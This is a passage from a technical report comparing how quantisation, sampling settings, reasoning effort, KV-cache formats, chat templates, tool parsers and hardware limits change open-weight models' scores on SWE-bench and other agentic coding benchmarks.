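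Leaving out the timed-out runs would mislead in the other direction, like leaving out the execution errors in Red Hat's tests. If none of the timed-out runs had produced a correct patch, BF16 would have resolved 181 of its remaining 225 instances (80%) and Q8_0 would have resolved 202 of its remaining 489 (41%). That difference is far too large to come from two nearly identical sets of weights.

The BF16 and vLLM runs scored 9.8 points apart, although both used the original 16-bit weights, except for a few numbers that the GGUF file stores at higher precision. This gap is the best evidence that the set-up mattered more than the rounding in this test. After reading the logs, Schwartz suspected that the time-outs were not genuine failures and planned to rerun the test with fewer agents at once.

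Only Q8_0 and Q5_K_M ran under similar conditions. Their scores differ by 1.6 points, about half a standard error. The test therefore shows no loss between 8 and 5 bits, but it could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

The Qwen team reports 69.2% for this model, 23 points above Schwartz's best run. Schwartz found no detailed description of the team's set-up. The team reports 51.6% for another of its models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, run with OpenHands, so part of the gap may come from the agent program.

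### The same score by another route

Mehboob and colleagues studied what 4-bit agents do before submitting a final answer, using programming contest problems from the OJBench benchmark. The agent writes a Python program, can run it on test input up to about five times, and then submits it. They tested Mistral's Devstral Small and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, each in BF16 and in 4-bit versions made with AWQ and GPTQ.

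The table shows how many of 345 attempts each version solved. The first number is the solutions the model submitted without running any code, and the second is those it submitted after at least one test run.

| Model | BF16 | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 17 + 10 | 0 + 25 | 3 + 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 + 18 | 17 + 15 | 17 + 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0 + 48 | 0 + 37 | 0 + 38 |
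| Devstral Small, 24B | 13 + 3 | 17 + 4 | 19 + 0 |

None of the eight quantised versions did significantly worse than its original after correction for multiple comparisons. But all six Qwen versions scored lower, and the 32B model lost about a fifth of its solutions. These six results are not fully independent, because both versions of each size are compared with the same BF16 runs. Still, the data fit a small loss at least as well as no loss. For the 32B model with AWQ, the 95% interval for the loss is 0.6 to 6.1 points.

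The clearest change is in how the 7B model worked. In BF16 it solved most of its problems without running any code, but with AWQ it always ran the code first, even on the eight of those problems that it solved again. The number of problems it solved fell only slightly, from 27 to 25.

Devstral, by contrast, tried to run code on 42% of problems in BF16 but only 21% with GPTQ, and nearly all of those GPTQ attempts were badly formatted. After quantisation, its programs crashed less often but more often gave wrong answers or ran too slowly. This shift was statistically significant for both 4-bit versions, although Devstral's score, if anything, rose slightly.

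### Errors that the agent has room to correct

Behaviour can also get worse without affecting the score, as Jang and colleagues found in customer-service tests on a benchmark called τ²-bench. The agent has a fixed list of tools. In the telecom tasks the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, which the agent is supposed to ask the customer to use. An agent that calls one of the customer's tools itself gets an error message and can try something else, but the episode ends after ten failed calls.

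They ran each version of a model four times on 114 tasks. These are the results for the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on the telecom tasks:

| | BF16 | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools outside the agent's list | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per episode | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Episodes that ended because of too many errors | 5 of 456 | 46 of 456 |
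| Episodes with a failed call that still succeeded | 55% | 55% |

The 4-bit version made two and a half times as many failed calls, but each failed call was no more likely to ruin an episode than before quantisation. The allowance of ten errors was usually enough to cover the extra failures. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most five failed calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 points to 7.5, and with at most two it grew to 16.7. They calculated these figures from finished episodes instead of rerunning the agents under the stricter limits, and a model told about the limit might have behaved differently.

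All but 3 of the 4-bit version's 1,646 calls to unavailable tools named a tool that the BF16 version had also wrongly called. To explain this, Jang and colleagues argue that a small rounding error can change the choice of tool when the original model gives the right one only a slightly higher probability than a wrong one, but not when the gap is large. The results for Qwen3.6-27B support this explanation, since it called a wrong tool in only 0.4% of cases in BF16 and 0.5% at 4 bits. However, a high error rate in the original model did not always lead to a large increase at 4 bits. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 started from almost the same high rate, 19.3%, and rose only to 23.1%.

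When the agent program reminded the 4-bit Gemma model of its tools after each failed call, its wrong calls fell from 1,646 to 82 and its score rose to 71.3%.

Neither team used SWE-bench. OJBench tasks require one short program each, and τ²-bench involves no programming, so their percentages don't carry over to SWE-bench. The agent's ability to recover from mistakes probably does. On SWE-bench, too, a model that types a bad command sees the error and can try again, and the grader checks only the final patch. A quantised copy could therefore make many more mistakes and keep its score, though its runs would take longer. But with a tight limit on steps or time, the same mistakes could leave some instances unsolved. The confusion over tool names should matter less in a program like mini-SWE-agent, which has only one tool.

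### Damage that short tests miss

Many quantised models come with benchmark results that show almost no loss, but these results can mislead because the benchmarks often consist of single questions. When the coding company Poolside compressed its mixture-of-experts model Laguna XS.2, the failed attempts lost quality mostly on agentic coding benchmarks and much less on traditional single-turn ones, according to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

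Poolside's first 4-bit version, made with AWQ, was noticeably worse than the original. The team found that unusually large activations built up from about layer 30 of the model's 40, so it kept the last ten layers at 8 bits, which made the loss marginal. For NVFP4, mixing precisions was not enough, and the team had to train the quantised model further until its predictions matched the original's.

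*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) gives a clearer example from Qwen3.8-27B. A 3-bit version by researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria scores 96.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 97.7% for BF16. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, it completes only 63% as many tasks as BF16. An average DeepSWE task takes about 150 tool calls, so small errors have many more chances to affect the result.

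*Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, August 2026) found the same contrast with UD-Q2_K_XL, a 2-bit file from Unsloth. The 2-bit version did no worse than BF16 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, but it scored noticeably lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent has to solve on the command line. Even on the tasks that both versions solved, the 2-bit version wrote about a quarter more text, which cancelled some of the speed gained from the smaller file.

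The way a developer summarises results can also hide a loss. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that Nvidia chose among 4-bit versions of Nemotron 3.5 Super partly by their median accuracy recovery, which is the median across benchmarks of the 4-bit score divided by the BF16 score. A median barely reacts to one bad result, so a version could do poorly on the only long coding test and still show almost full recovery. Nvidia also compared how much text each version wrote, which could reveal some of the damage.

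### At 3 bits, the method decides

The best data on quantisation below 4 bits come from Kim and Unsloth, who both tested Qwen3.8-27B on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE and on 82 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kim used Claude Code with one attempt per DeepSWE task, while Unsloth used mini-SWE-agent with at least three attempts. Kim read Unsloth's DeepSWE results off a chart. The last two columns compare each file with BF16 in the same tester's set-up.

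| File | Tester | Average bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | DeepSWE, share of BF16 | Terminal-Bench, share of BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | Unsloth | 16 | 45.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS | Unsloth | 4.16 | 41.0 | 90% | 94% |
| Unsloth UD-Q3_K_XL | Unsloth | 3.80 | 42.5 | 93% | 96% |
| EXL3, labelled 3.00 | Unsloth | 3.77 | 35.3 | 77% | 93% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ3_S | Unsloth | 3.47 | 39.0 | 85% | 101% |
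| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | Unsloth | 3.00 | 29.0 | 63% | 87% |
| EXL3, labelled 2.20 | Unsloth | 2.91 | 11.0 | 24% | 73% |
| Unsloth UD-Q2_K_XL | Unsloth | 2.85 | 33.0 | 72% | 90% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_XS | Unsloth | 2.27 | 14.5 | 32% | 69% |
| BF16 | Kim | 16 | 44 | 100% | 100% |
| NariQ 3.0 | Kim | 3.00 | 47 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ 2.5 | Kim | 2.50 | 46 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ 2.0 | Kim | 2.00 | 33 | 75% | 84% |

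Four of these files average between 2.85 and 3.00 bits per weight, but their DeepSWE results range from 24% to 107% of BF16's, so a general statement about "3-bit models" is almost meaningless. The labels can also mislead. The EXL3 file labelled 3.00 averages 3.77 bits per weight when Kim counts every part of the text model, which is more than some files with a 3 in their name.

NariQ, Kim's own method, uses sample text differently from most others. Kim recorded the BF16 model working as an agent on software tasks and measured the quantised model's errors only on tokens that the BF16 model had written, leaving out the file contents and command output that the model reads but doesn't have to produce. Kim also excluded every project that appears in DeepSWE from the sample. Calibrating on coding alone lowered performance on other tasks. An early 2-bit version scored 77.3% on AIME, compared with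 97.7% for the original model, and adding general text to the sample raised its score to 86.0%.

Kim's results for 3.0 and 2.5 bits are impressive but not conclusive. On DeepSWE's finer measure, the average share of new tests passed per task, the 3.0-bit file scored 1.9 points above BF16 with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with a real loss of 4 points. The 2.0-bit file lost 7.3 points on this measure and 10.2 on Terminal-Bench, both more than two standard errors. Kim and Unsloth each tested their own files, and nobody else appears to have repeated Kim's agent tests.

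All twelve quantised files in Unsloth's full DeepSWE results solved fewer tasks than BF16, including the one at 4.16 bits. That file solved about five fewer, which could be chance, and if BF16 scored high by luck, every file would look worse than it is. Even so, the results don't support a claim that quantising to 4 bits causes no loss.

### Large mixture-of-experts models

Some very large models can still do long tasks at nominally 1 bit. Unsloth reports that its smallest version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 65.8% on DeepSWE and 69.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and that a 1-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 54.0% and 68.3% on the same tests. The uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B scored about 40% on DeepSWE in Unsloth's tests. A bigger model at very low precision can therefore beat a smaller one at full precision, at least in the publisher's own tests. Measuring how much each model lost requires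 the original model's score in the same set-up, and outsiders have yet to confirm the figures.

Other evidence on large models is less favourable. In *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, Umans, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, criticised a 4-bit (NVFP4) version of GLM-5.2. This version's published results were within about a point of the FP8 version's on all five benchmarks covered, but none of these was SWE-bench or another long agent task. Umans also noted that the 4-bit version had no quantisation-aware training, which it considers important for NVFP4 quality. Umans decided against the 4-bit version and recommends its own FP8 service for production work, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

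A model's size alone therefore doesn't determine whether it will still perform well when quantised to 4 bits. The small Laguna model's last layers needed special treatment, and most developers don't publish their failed attempts.

### From 8 bits down to 1

In several independent tests, quantising to 8 bits lowered scores little, if at all. Red Hat's BF16 and FP8 copies of Qwen3.8-27B had nearly the same average score on Verified. Jang and colleagues found no significant drop in score in any of their models at 8 bits, and Poolside measured no loss in Laguna XS.2. This is the best-supported of the favourable results, though none of these tests would have detected a loss of one or two points.

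A well-made 4-bit file usually scores within a few points of the original. Migdał found that the Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.8-27B matched BF16 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kim cites tests in which Nvidia's NVFP4 version came within 1.6 points of BF16 on the same benchmark and solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks. Migdał's test had only 89 tasks, so a single run has a standard error of about five points. It also used files that Unsloth replaced three days after the release of the llama.cpp build used in the test, so nobody can download the same ones now.

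Some older 4-bit results are much worse. *Quantization matters* (Willison, 2024) reports a test of Qwen2.5 32B on code-editing exercises by Paul Gauthier, the creator of Aider. The BF16 model scored 71.4% and a Q4_K_M file scored 53.4%. No later 4-bit comparison shows a loss of that size, so a fault in the file or the settings seems at least as likely a cause as ordinary rounding error.

There is little evidence from SWE-bench itself at 4 bits. Schwartz's 4-bit files scored between 19 and 57, while BF16 scored 28, and these results are too erratic to use. *Jet-QSparse* (2026) includes BF16 and NVFP4 runs on Verified, but it studies 4-bit attention and caches, not weights. It describes those runs as exploratory and does not conclude that the two formats are equivalent. A loss of three or four points on Verified at 4 bits therefore remains possible.

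At around 3 bits, most quantised model files perform substantially worse on long tasks, and the quantisation method matters more than the exact file size. Kim's results suggest that this loss is avoidable for one model, but it is unknown whether that holds for other models and agent programs.

Quantising to 2 bits usually lowers scores. In the tests of Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.8-27B, every file except Kim's, at 2.5 bits, lost between a quarter and nearly all of the solved tasks. The smaller model lost far more, but the files were also made with different versions of Unsloth's method, so size may not explain the whole difference.

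Only the very large models have shown useful results at 1 bit. Migdał's 1-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B did about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and did worse with longer reasoning because they often used up their token budget before answering. Unsloth advises against using its 1-bit files of this model as agents, since they may repeat themselves endlessly or fail to call tools at all.

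## Which inference settings change the score of the same weights?

Two runs with the same weights and agent program can get different scores because the tester also chooses the inference settings. Changing the temperature or reasoning effort has moved scores by more than ten points. Most other settings matter less, or matter only once memory or time runs out.

### Sampling

For every possible next token x, the model calculates a number z(x), and the engine converts these numbers into probabilities. The temperature T controls how far the probabilities favour the top candidates:

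p(x) = exp(z(x) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z(y) ÷ T)

Suppose a model is repairing Django's username pattern and has just written the backslash of `\Z`. At temperature 1, it gives `Z` a 75% probability of coming next.

| Next letter | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z (correct) | 100% | 85.3% | 75% | 63.3% |
| z (an error in older versions of Python) | 0 | 12.9% | 20% | 26.2% |
| A (matches the start of the text) | 0 | 1.8% | 5% | 10.4% |

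Three further settings remove unlikely tokens before the engine draws one. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a given fraction of the most likely token's. At temperature 1, a top-k of 2, a top-p of 0.9 or a min-p of 0.1 would each remove the A but leave the wrong z.

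Engines also apply these steps in different orders. By default, llama.cpp removes unlikely tokens before applying the temperature, while vLLM applies the temperature first. With a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, vLLM would keep only the Z in this example, because the temperature has already raised its probability to 85.3%. llama.cpp would keep both letters and write the wrong one 13% of the time.

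Developers recommend quite different values. Schwartz used the Qwen team's values for Qwen3.5-2B, and *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's for the gpt-oss models. The last two rows show the engines' usual defaults.

| Model or engine | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Min-p | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss | 1.0 | 1.0 | not given | not given | not given |
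| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.0 | 0.95 | not given | not given | not given |
| llama.cpp | 0.8 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| vLLM | 1.0 | 1.0 | off | 0 | 0 |

vLLM normally replaces its own defaults with the developer's values if the model comes with a settings file. Someone who compares a BF16 model in vLLM with a GGUF file in llama.cpp, and sets nothing by hand, may therefore be comparing two sampling methods as well as two precisions.

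The values for Kimi K2 Thinking come from Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. After the model's release, users reported odd benchmark scores, and the company traced a significant portion of the cases to wrong sampling settings. It now enforces the two values on its own service. It had tested an earlier Kimi K2 model at 0.6, so settings copied from a model's predecessor may be wrong.

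The best measurements on SWE-bench Verified come from repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which setting the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-Preview's score by 11 points but Qwen3-32B's by less than two. Nobody appears to have tested top-p, top-k or min-p separately on the benchmark.

### Why penalties can damage code

Repetition and presence penalties make the engine less likely to choose tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from z(x) for each such token. A penalty of 1.5 multiplies the token's probability by e^−1.5, or about 0.22, before the engine rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

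A presence penalty can improve prose, but code has to repeat names exactly. If a function defines `username`, later lines must use the same spelling. Suppose the model gives `username` a probability of 90% and `user_name`, which hasn't appeared yet, 10%. With a presence penalty of 1.5, the weights become 0.20 and 0.10, and the chance of the wrong name rises to 33%. A repetition penalty is similar but scales the logit z(x) instead of subtracting from it. In some engines it also counts tokens in the prompt, which would include every name in the files the agent has read.

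The Qwen team nevertheless recommends a penalty of 1.5 for its 2-billion-parameter model. Small models easily get stuck repeating themselves, and a run that never ends scores zero, so the penalty may prevent more failures than it causes. Schwartz's 2-bit files still looped until they timed out, despite the penalty. Schwartz has called for a controlled test of the sampling settings, which would also show how much the penalty lowers SWE-bench scores.

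### Reasoning effort

Many models can write out their reasoning before each action, and some have several effort levels. Higher effort lets the model compare more explanations of a bug before it edits anything, but uses more tokens.

On SWE-rebench's 48 newest problems in January 2026, gpt-oss-120b scored 22.7% at the standard setting and 37.0% at high reasoning effort. SWE-rebench reported that high effort nearly doubled the score, though the increase was 1.6-fold. The gap of 14.3 points is about seven problems, and 3.4 times the standard error implied by the leaderboard's figures. The share of problems solved at least once in five attempts also rose, from 39.6% to 62.5%.

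Other models gained much less:

| Model | Lower effort | Higher effort | Tokens per problem, lower and higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 37.0% | 0.88 million, 1.67 million |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.7% | 44.3% | 1.09 million, 1.57 million |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.4% | 61.5% | 0.91 million, 1.82 million |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.2% | 58.6% | 0.68 million, 1.77 million |

The last row comes from SWE-rebench's February 2026 set of 57 problems. None of the three smaller gains reaches two standard errors.

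In September 2025, GPT-5 scored lower at high reasoning effort than at medium. SWE-rebench first suspected its limit of 80 steps, but doubling the limit raised the high-effort score only from 36.3% to 38.3%. It then suspected that the model could not see its own reasoning from earlier steps. Some agent programs and interfaces remove that reasoning before sending the conversation back, so the model has to work out again why it opened a file. SWE-rebench has since kept the reasoning for OpenAI's models, and Moonshot AI checks that users of its thinking models send that reasoning back.

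Mavrin measured gpt-oss-20b at 53.3% on SWE-bench Verified with medium reasoning effort and 60.4% with high, close to OpenAI's figures of 53.2% and 60.7%. The high-effort runs often exceeded the context window of about 131,000 tokens, and Mavrin reran those until the agent finished. Counting each overflow as a failure would have made the gain from high effort smaller.

More reasoning can also fail to help. *Viability of local models for coding* (Böckeler, 2026) describes small 4-bit models that repeatedly second-guessed their conclusions. With reasoning off, they were faster and did as well or slightly better. This informal test covered only a few tasks, but it suggests that the highest reasoning setting may not be best for a small model.

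The option that turns reasoning on or off can cause mistakes because its name varies between models. Desigeek turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-27B in vLLM with `enable_thinking`, but for Kimi K2.5 the option is `thinking`. Templates usually ignore unrecognized options, so the wrong name would probably leave reasoning on without any warning.

### When the issue falls out of the window

The context window has to hold the instructions, the issue, every command and its output, and the model's next reply. Böckeler found that the default window sizes in programs for running models locally were far too small for agents. Small tasks sometimes worked with 32,000 tokens, but many needed 64,000.

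Ollama, one of the most popular programs for running models locally, used a default context length of 4,096 tokens for much of 2025. If a conversation is too long, Ollama keeps the system instructions and the newest message and drops the oldest of the other messages. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, the issue 700, a source file 2,000 and a test log 1,000. The total is 4,700, so Ollama drops the issue. Without the issue in its context, the model may edit unrelated code or declare the work finished, and the grader records an ordinary failure.

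Other engines return an error if the conversation doesn't fit, so the failure is visible. The agent program can also have its own limit. Desigeek found that Aider was giving MiniMax-M2.1 only 1,024 tokens of conversation history, although the engine allowed far more. Raising the limit to 8,192 removed this unfair restriction, but the model still ran out of context 43 times on 34 exercises.

### The memory for one long trajectory

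Longer windows need more memory because the KV cache grows with every token. AWS's *KV Cache Quantization* gives the formula:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the engine stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, then combines their values. Heads are parallel copies of this process within a layer.

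Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and 8 KV heads of size 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, each token takes 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes in the KV cache. A trajectory of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 26.2 GB, more than the roughly 20 GB that the model's weights take up in Q4_K_M. On a graphics card with 24 GB, those weights would leave room for about 15,000 tokens, even if nothing else used the memory.

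In llama.cpp's 8-bit format, the cache for the same trajectory would take 13.9 GB, and in its simplest 4-bit format 7.4 GB. Some newer models need a much smaller cache even before it is quantized. In gpt-oss-20b, some layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, and most layers of the Qwen3.5 models use a form of attention whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

OpenAI states that gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB of memory. According to Mavrin, that is enough to load the model but not to run it as a coding agent with 128,000 tokens of context.

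### What a quantised cache costs

Rounding the cache adds small errors to what the model retrieves about earlier text. As with weights, most of the error comes from a few very large numbers. In April 2026, llama.cpp began rotating the numbers before rounding them. A pair such as (8, 0) becomes (5.66, 5.66), which has the same length but a smaller maximum. The engine rotates the new token's numbers in the same way, so the rotation itself doesn't change the result of comparing them with the keys.

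When ggerganov (2026), in *llama : rotate activations for better quantization*, proposed this change, he published perplexities with and without it:

| Model | 16-bit cache | 8-bit, before and after | 4-bit (Q4_0), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 13.67 | 13.91, 13.67 | 62.02, 46.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.32 | 7.32, 7.32 | 7.65, 7.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.69 | 7.69, 7.69 | 7.85, 7.79 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8.33 | 8.33, 8.33 | 8.35, 8.34 |

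With rotation, an 8-bit cache made practically no difference to any of the four models. A 4-bit cache ruined the smallest one and barely affected Qwen3.5 4B. Before the change, another user in the same discussion tested Qwen3.5 9B and found that keys are more sensitive than values. Storing only the keys at 4 bits gave a KL divergence of 0.0054, compared with 0.0037 for storing only the values at 4 bits.

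These results are weak evidence of how a model will perform in an agent's run, because perplexity tests usually use short passages. One tester in the discussion used 512 tokens at a time, and another asked what would happen at 100,000.

Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, tested an FP8 cache on much longer texts. On reasoning tests with long answers, it lowered the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking by at most one or two points and that of Qwen3.5-27B by at most 0.7. On a test of finding passages in long conversations, Llama 3.3 70B kept 97 to 98% of its score. The researchers used the simplest scaling, without calibration, and expect calibrated scales to do better.

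They also found that on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, an FP8 cache cut accuracy from 91% to 13% on a test of finding one fact in 128,000 tokens. The chip added up contributions from all those tokens with too little precision, so small errors accumulated. Accuracy recovered to 89% once vLLM regularly moved the partial sums into a more precise store. Anyone who tested an FP8 cache on such long texts before this fix would probably have blamed the format for a fault in the engine.

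Models also differ in how sensitive they are to a smaller KV cache. In *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, localbench tested each model with three cache formats on one machine, with llama.cpp's rotation switched on, and found that Gemma 4 was sensitive to the cache format but Qwen 3.6 was not. Marie (2026) also found virtually no loss for Qwen 3.6 in *Qwen3.6-27B KV Cache Quantization in vLLM*. According to *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, vLLM's developers compared FP8 with 4-bit and 3-bit caches and still consider FP8 the default choice.

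Desigeek's conclusion that an FP8 cache is worth using only with calibration has weak support. On the first attempt, the model solved 12 of the 34 exercises with an FP8 cache, calibrated or not, and 10 with the default cache. After the second attempt, the FP8 totals were 29 with calibration and 25 without, a gap of about 1.2 standard errors. Apart from the exploratory runs in *Jet-QSparse*, there seem to be no published tests of quantised caches on SWE-bench.

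### A correct tool call that never arrives

Besides the chat template, the engine needs a parser to find the tool calls in the model's reply. A fault in either can give a good model a low score.

The best-documented case is Kimi K2 in vLLM. A vLLM contributor sent the model 4,000 requests that Moonshot AI uses to check such set-ups. Moonshot AI's own service had returned 1,286 tool calls, all valid. vLLM at first returned 248, of which 218 were valid. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the difference to three faults.

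The most damaging problem was that the prompt lacked the final marker that signals the start of the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that the model's template code listed by name, and the option for this marker was not listed. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text and called no tool.

Another fault occurred when an earlier message had no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, which the template wasn't written to handle, so a fragment of code ended up in the middle of the conversation.

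The parser caused the third problem. It looked for the tool's name after the full stop in each call's label, as in `functions.search:2`. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2` instead, usually because that form had appeared earlier in the conversation. The parser found no full stop, stopped with an error and discarded an otherwise correct call.

With the template repaired, vLLM returned 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid. Many of the invalid calls were to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot AI's service prevents these errors by blocking any token that would lead to an unavailable tool, which vLLM could not yet do for this model.

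In a SWE-bench run, a discarded tool call leaves a file unread or an edit unmade. Some agent programs then prompt the model to try again. Others treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the task and submit an empty patch.

Mavrin suspects that a similar problem caused the poor results of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI published a score of 62.4% on Verified for this model, but SWE-bench's own leaderboard lists 26%. Vals AI measured 33.6%, and Red Hat's scores were similarly low. In the leaderboard's logs, the model had called an editing tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the agent program didn't offer it. OpenAI had evidently trained the model with that tool.

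Mavrin reproduced OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b by giving the model the tools it seemed trained to use and sending it messages in its original format, without the usual conversion to a general one. Mavrin changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the format alone contributes. Different reasoning settings may also explain part of the gap for the larger model.

Even agent programs with the same kinds of tools use different names for the tools' parameters. In the tool that replaces a passage in a file, the parameter for the old passage is `old_text` in Pi, `oldString` in OpenCode and `old_string` in Claude Code, according to Böckeler. The local models Böckeler tried often got such names wrong but could usually correct themselves.

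### One model from many providers

People who can't run a large open-weight model at home often rent access to it. Moonshot AI uses its *K2 Vendor Verifier* to test whether different companies serve its models correctly. These results are for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, with 4,000 requests to each provider. The last column shows how closely each provider's model agreed with Moonshot AI's own service on when to call a tool.

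| Provider or engine | Tool calls | Valid calls | Share valid | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73.1% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
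| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Agreement is never perfect, because the model samples at random. It averaged 84% in repeated tests of Moonshot AI's own service, so a score above 80% is normal. Nebius's score of 50.6% is abnormally low, and its model called tools only half as often as the original.

A provider can also serve one model well and another badly. DeepInfra had no invalid calls with this version, but 13% of its calls with Kimi K2 Thinking were invalid. Moonshot AI sells access to its own models, so it gains from such comparisons, though it has published the testing program and half of the requests. The test doesn't include bug fixing, but a SWE-bench score for "Kimi K2" still needs the provider's name beside it.

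### How hardware speed enters the score

Under a fixed time limit, a slower set-up generates fewer tokens. At the speeds in llama.cpp's guide, Llama 3.1 8B can generate about 52,000 tokens in 30 minutes at 16 bits and 130,000 in a common 4-bit format. If a repair takes 80,000 tokens, only the 4-bit version can finish it in time. A time limit may explain why Schwartz's BF16 copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which timed out on 275 of 500 instances, scored below the quantised copies.

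The time per task also varies widely between models. With mini-SWE-agent, Vals AI measured an average of about 2 minutes for Grok 4 Fast and more than 15 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, so a 10-minute limit would lower Nemotron's score far more.

Running several agents at once slows each of them down. It can also fill the memory for the KV cache, which forces the engine to delete stored text and process it again. This is slow because the agent program resends the whole conversation at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the 50 requests total 2.55 million. At llama.cpp's 822 tokens a second, reading the final conversation once takes 2 minutes, while reading all 50 requests from the beginning takes 52 minutes.

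In February 2026, SWE-rebench found that most models could reuse more than 70% of the tokens from the cache, and many could reuse more than 90%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 reused only 15.7%. The most likely reason, according to SWE-rebench, was a shortage of cache memory in vLLM.

A limit on tokens or steps removes the effect of speed, but can still favour some models. SWE-rebench's 80-step limit stopped GLM-4.6 about twice as often as GLM-4.5. After SWE-rebench dropped the limit, Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 154 steps per problem. Britain's AI Security Institute found that newer models gain more than older ones from larger budgets, so a tight budget can hide part of their advantage.

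### Memory for the containers

The containers where the agent runs its commands also need memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how container memory affects the score by running one Claude model in the same agent program with different amounts of it.

Most of the experiments used Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose developers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. When Anthropic treated that amount as a hard limit, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of the runs, often because a brief peak in memory use made the system stop the container. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. With no limit, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than under the hard limit.

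The extra resources had begun to make the tasks easier. In one task, which requires fitting a statistical model, some language models start by installing several large Python packages. This works with plenty of memory but crashes a small container. Other language models write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. The memory limit determines which approach succeeds.

Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with up to five times the baseline memory. The score rose with every increase in memory, but by only 1.54 points in total, or about eight instances on Verified. Anthropic gives no margin of error. It expected a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. Its staff also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly at busy times, but they did not measure this.

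In a home setup, the model and the containers may share one computer's memory, so a larger KV cache can leave too little for the tests. Böckeler found that one model wrote better code on a Mac with 64 GB than on one with 48 GB, with all other settings the same, and wondered whether the larger machine loaded more of the model's experts. That is unlikely, because the model's design fixes how many experts each token uses. Chance or a shortage of memory on the smaller machine would be a simpler explanation.

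### The settings compared

| Setting | Effect on the score | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Zero cost one model 11 points and another less than 2 | Good: ten runs per set-up on Verified, but older models |
| Top-p, top-k, min-p | Unknown, probably small near the recommended values | Weak: no separate tests on SWE-bench |
| Repetition and presence penalties | Fewer endless loops, but more wrong names in code | Weak: follows from the method, not measured |
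| Reasoning effort | Usually higher, by 0 to 14 points; sometimes lower | Good for gpt-oss, mixed for other models |
| Short context window | Lower once trajectories no longer fit | Good on the cause, little on the size |
| 8-bit KV cache | Little or no loss for most models if the engine works properly | Moderate: long-text and reasoning tests, not SWE-bench |
| 4-bit KV cache | Anything from no visible loss to a useless model | Moderate: mostly perplexity and divergence |
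| Faulty template or parser | Lower, possibly by a great deal | Strong for lost tool calls, indirect for SWE-bench |
| Time limit on a slow or busy machine | Lower for the slower set-up | Moderate: many time-outs, but no controlled test |
| Five times the container memory | 1.54 points higher | Moderate: 2,270 attempts per setting, by one company |

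## How should a comparison of locally run models be set up?

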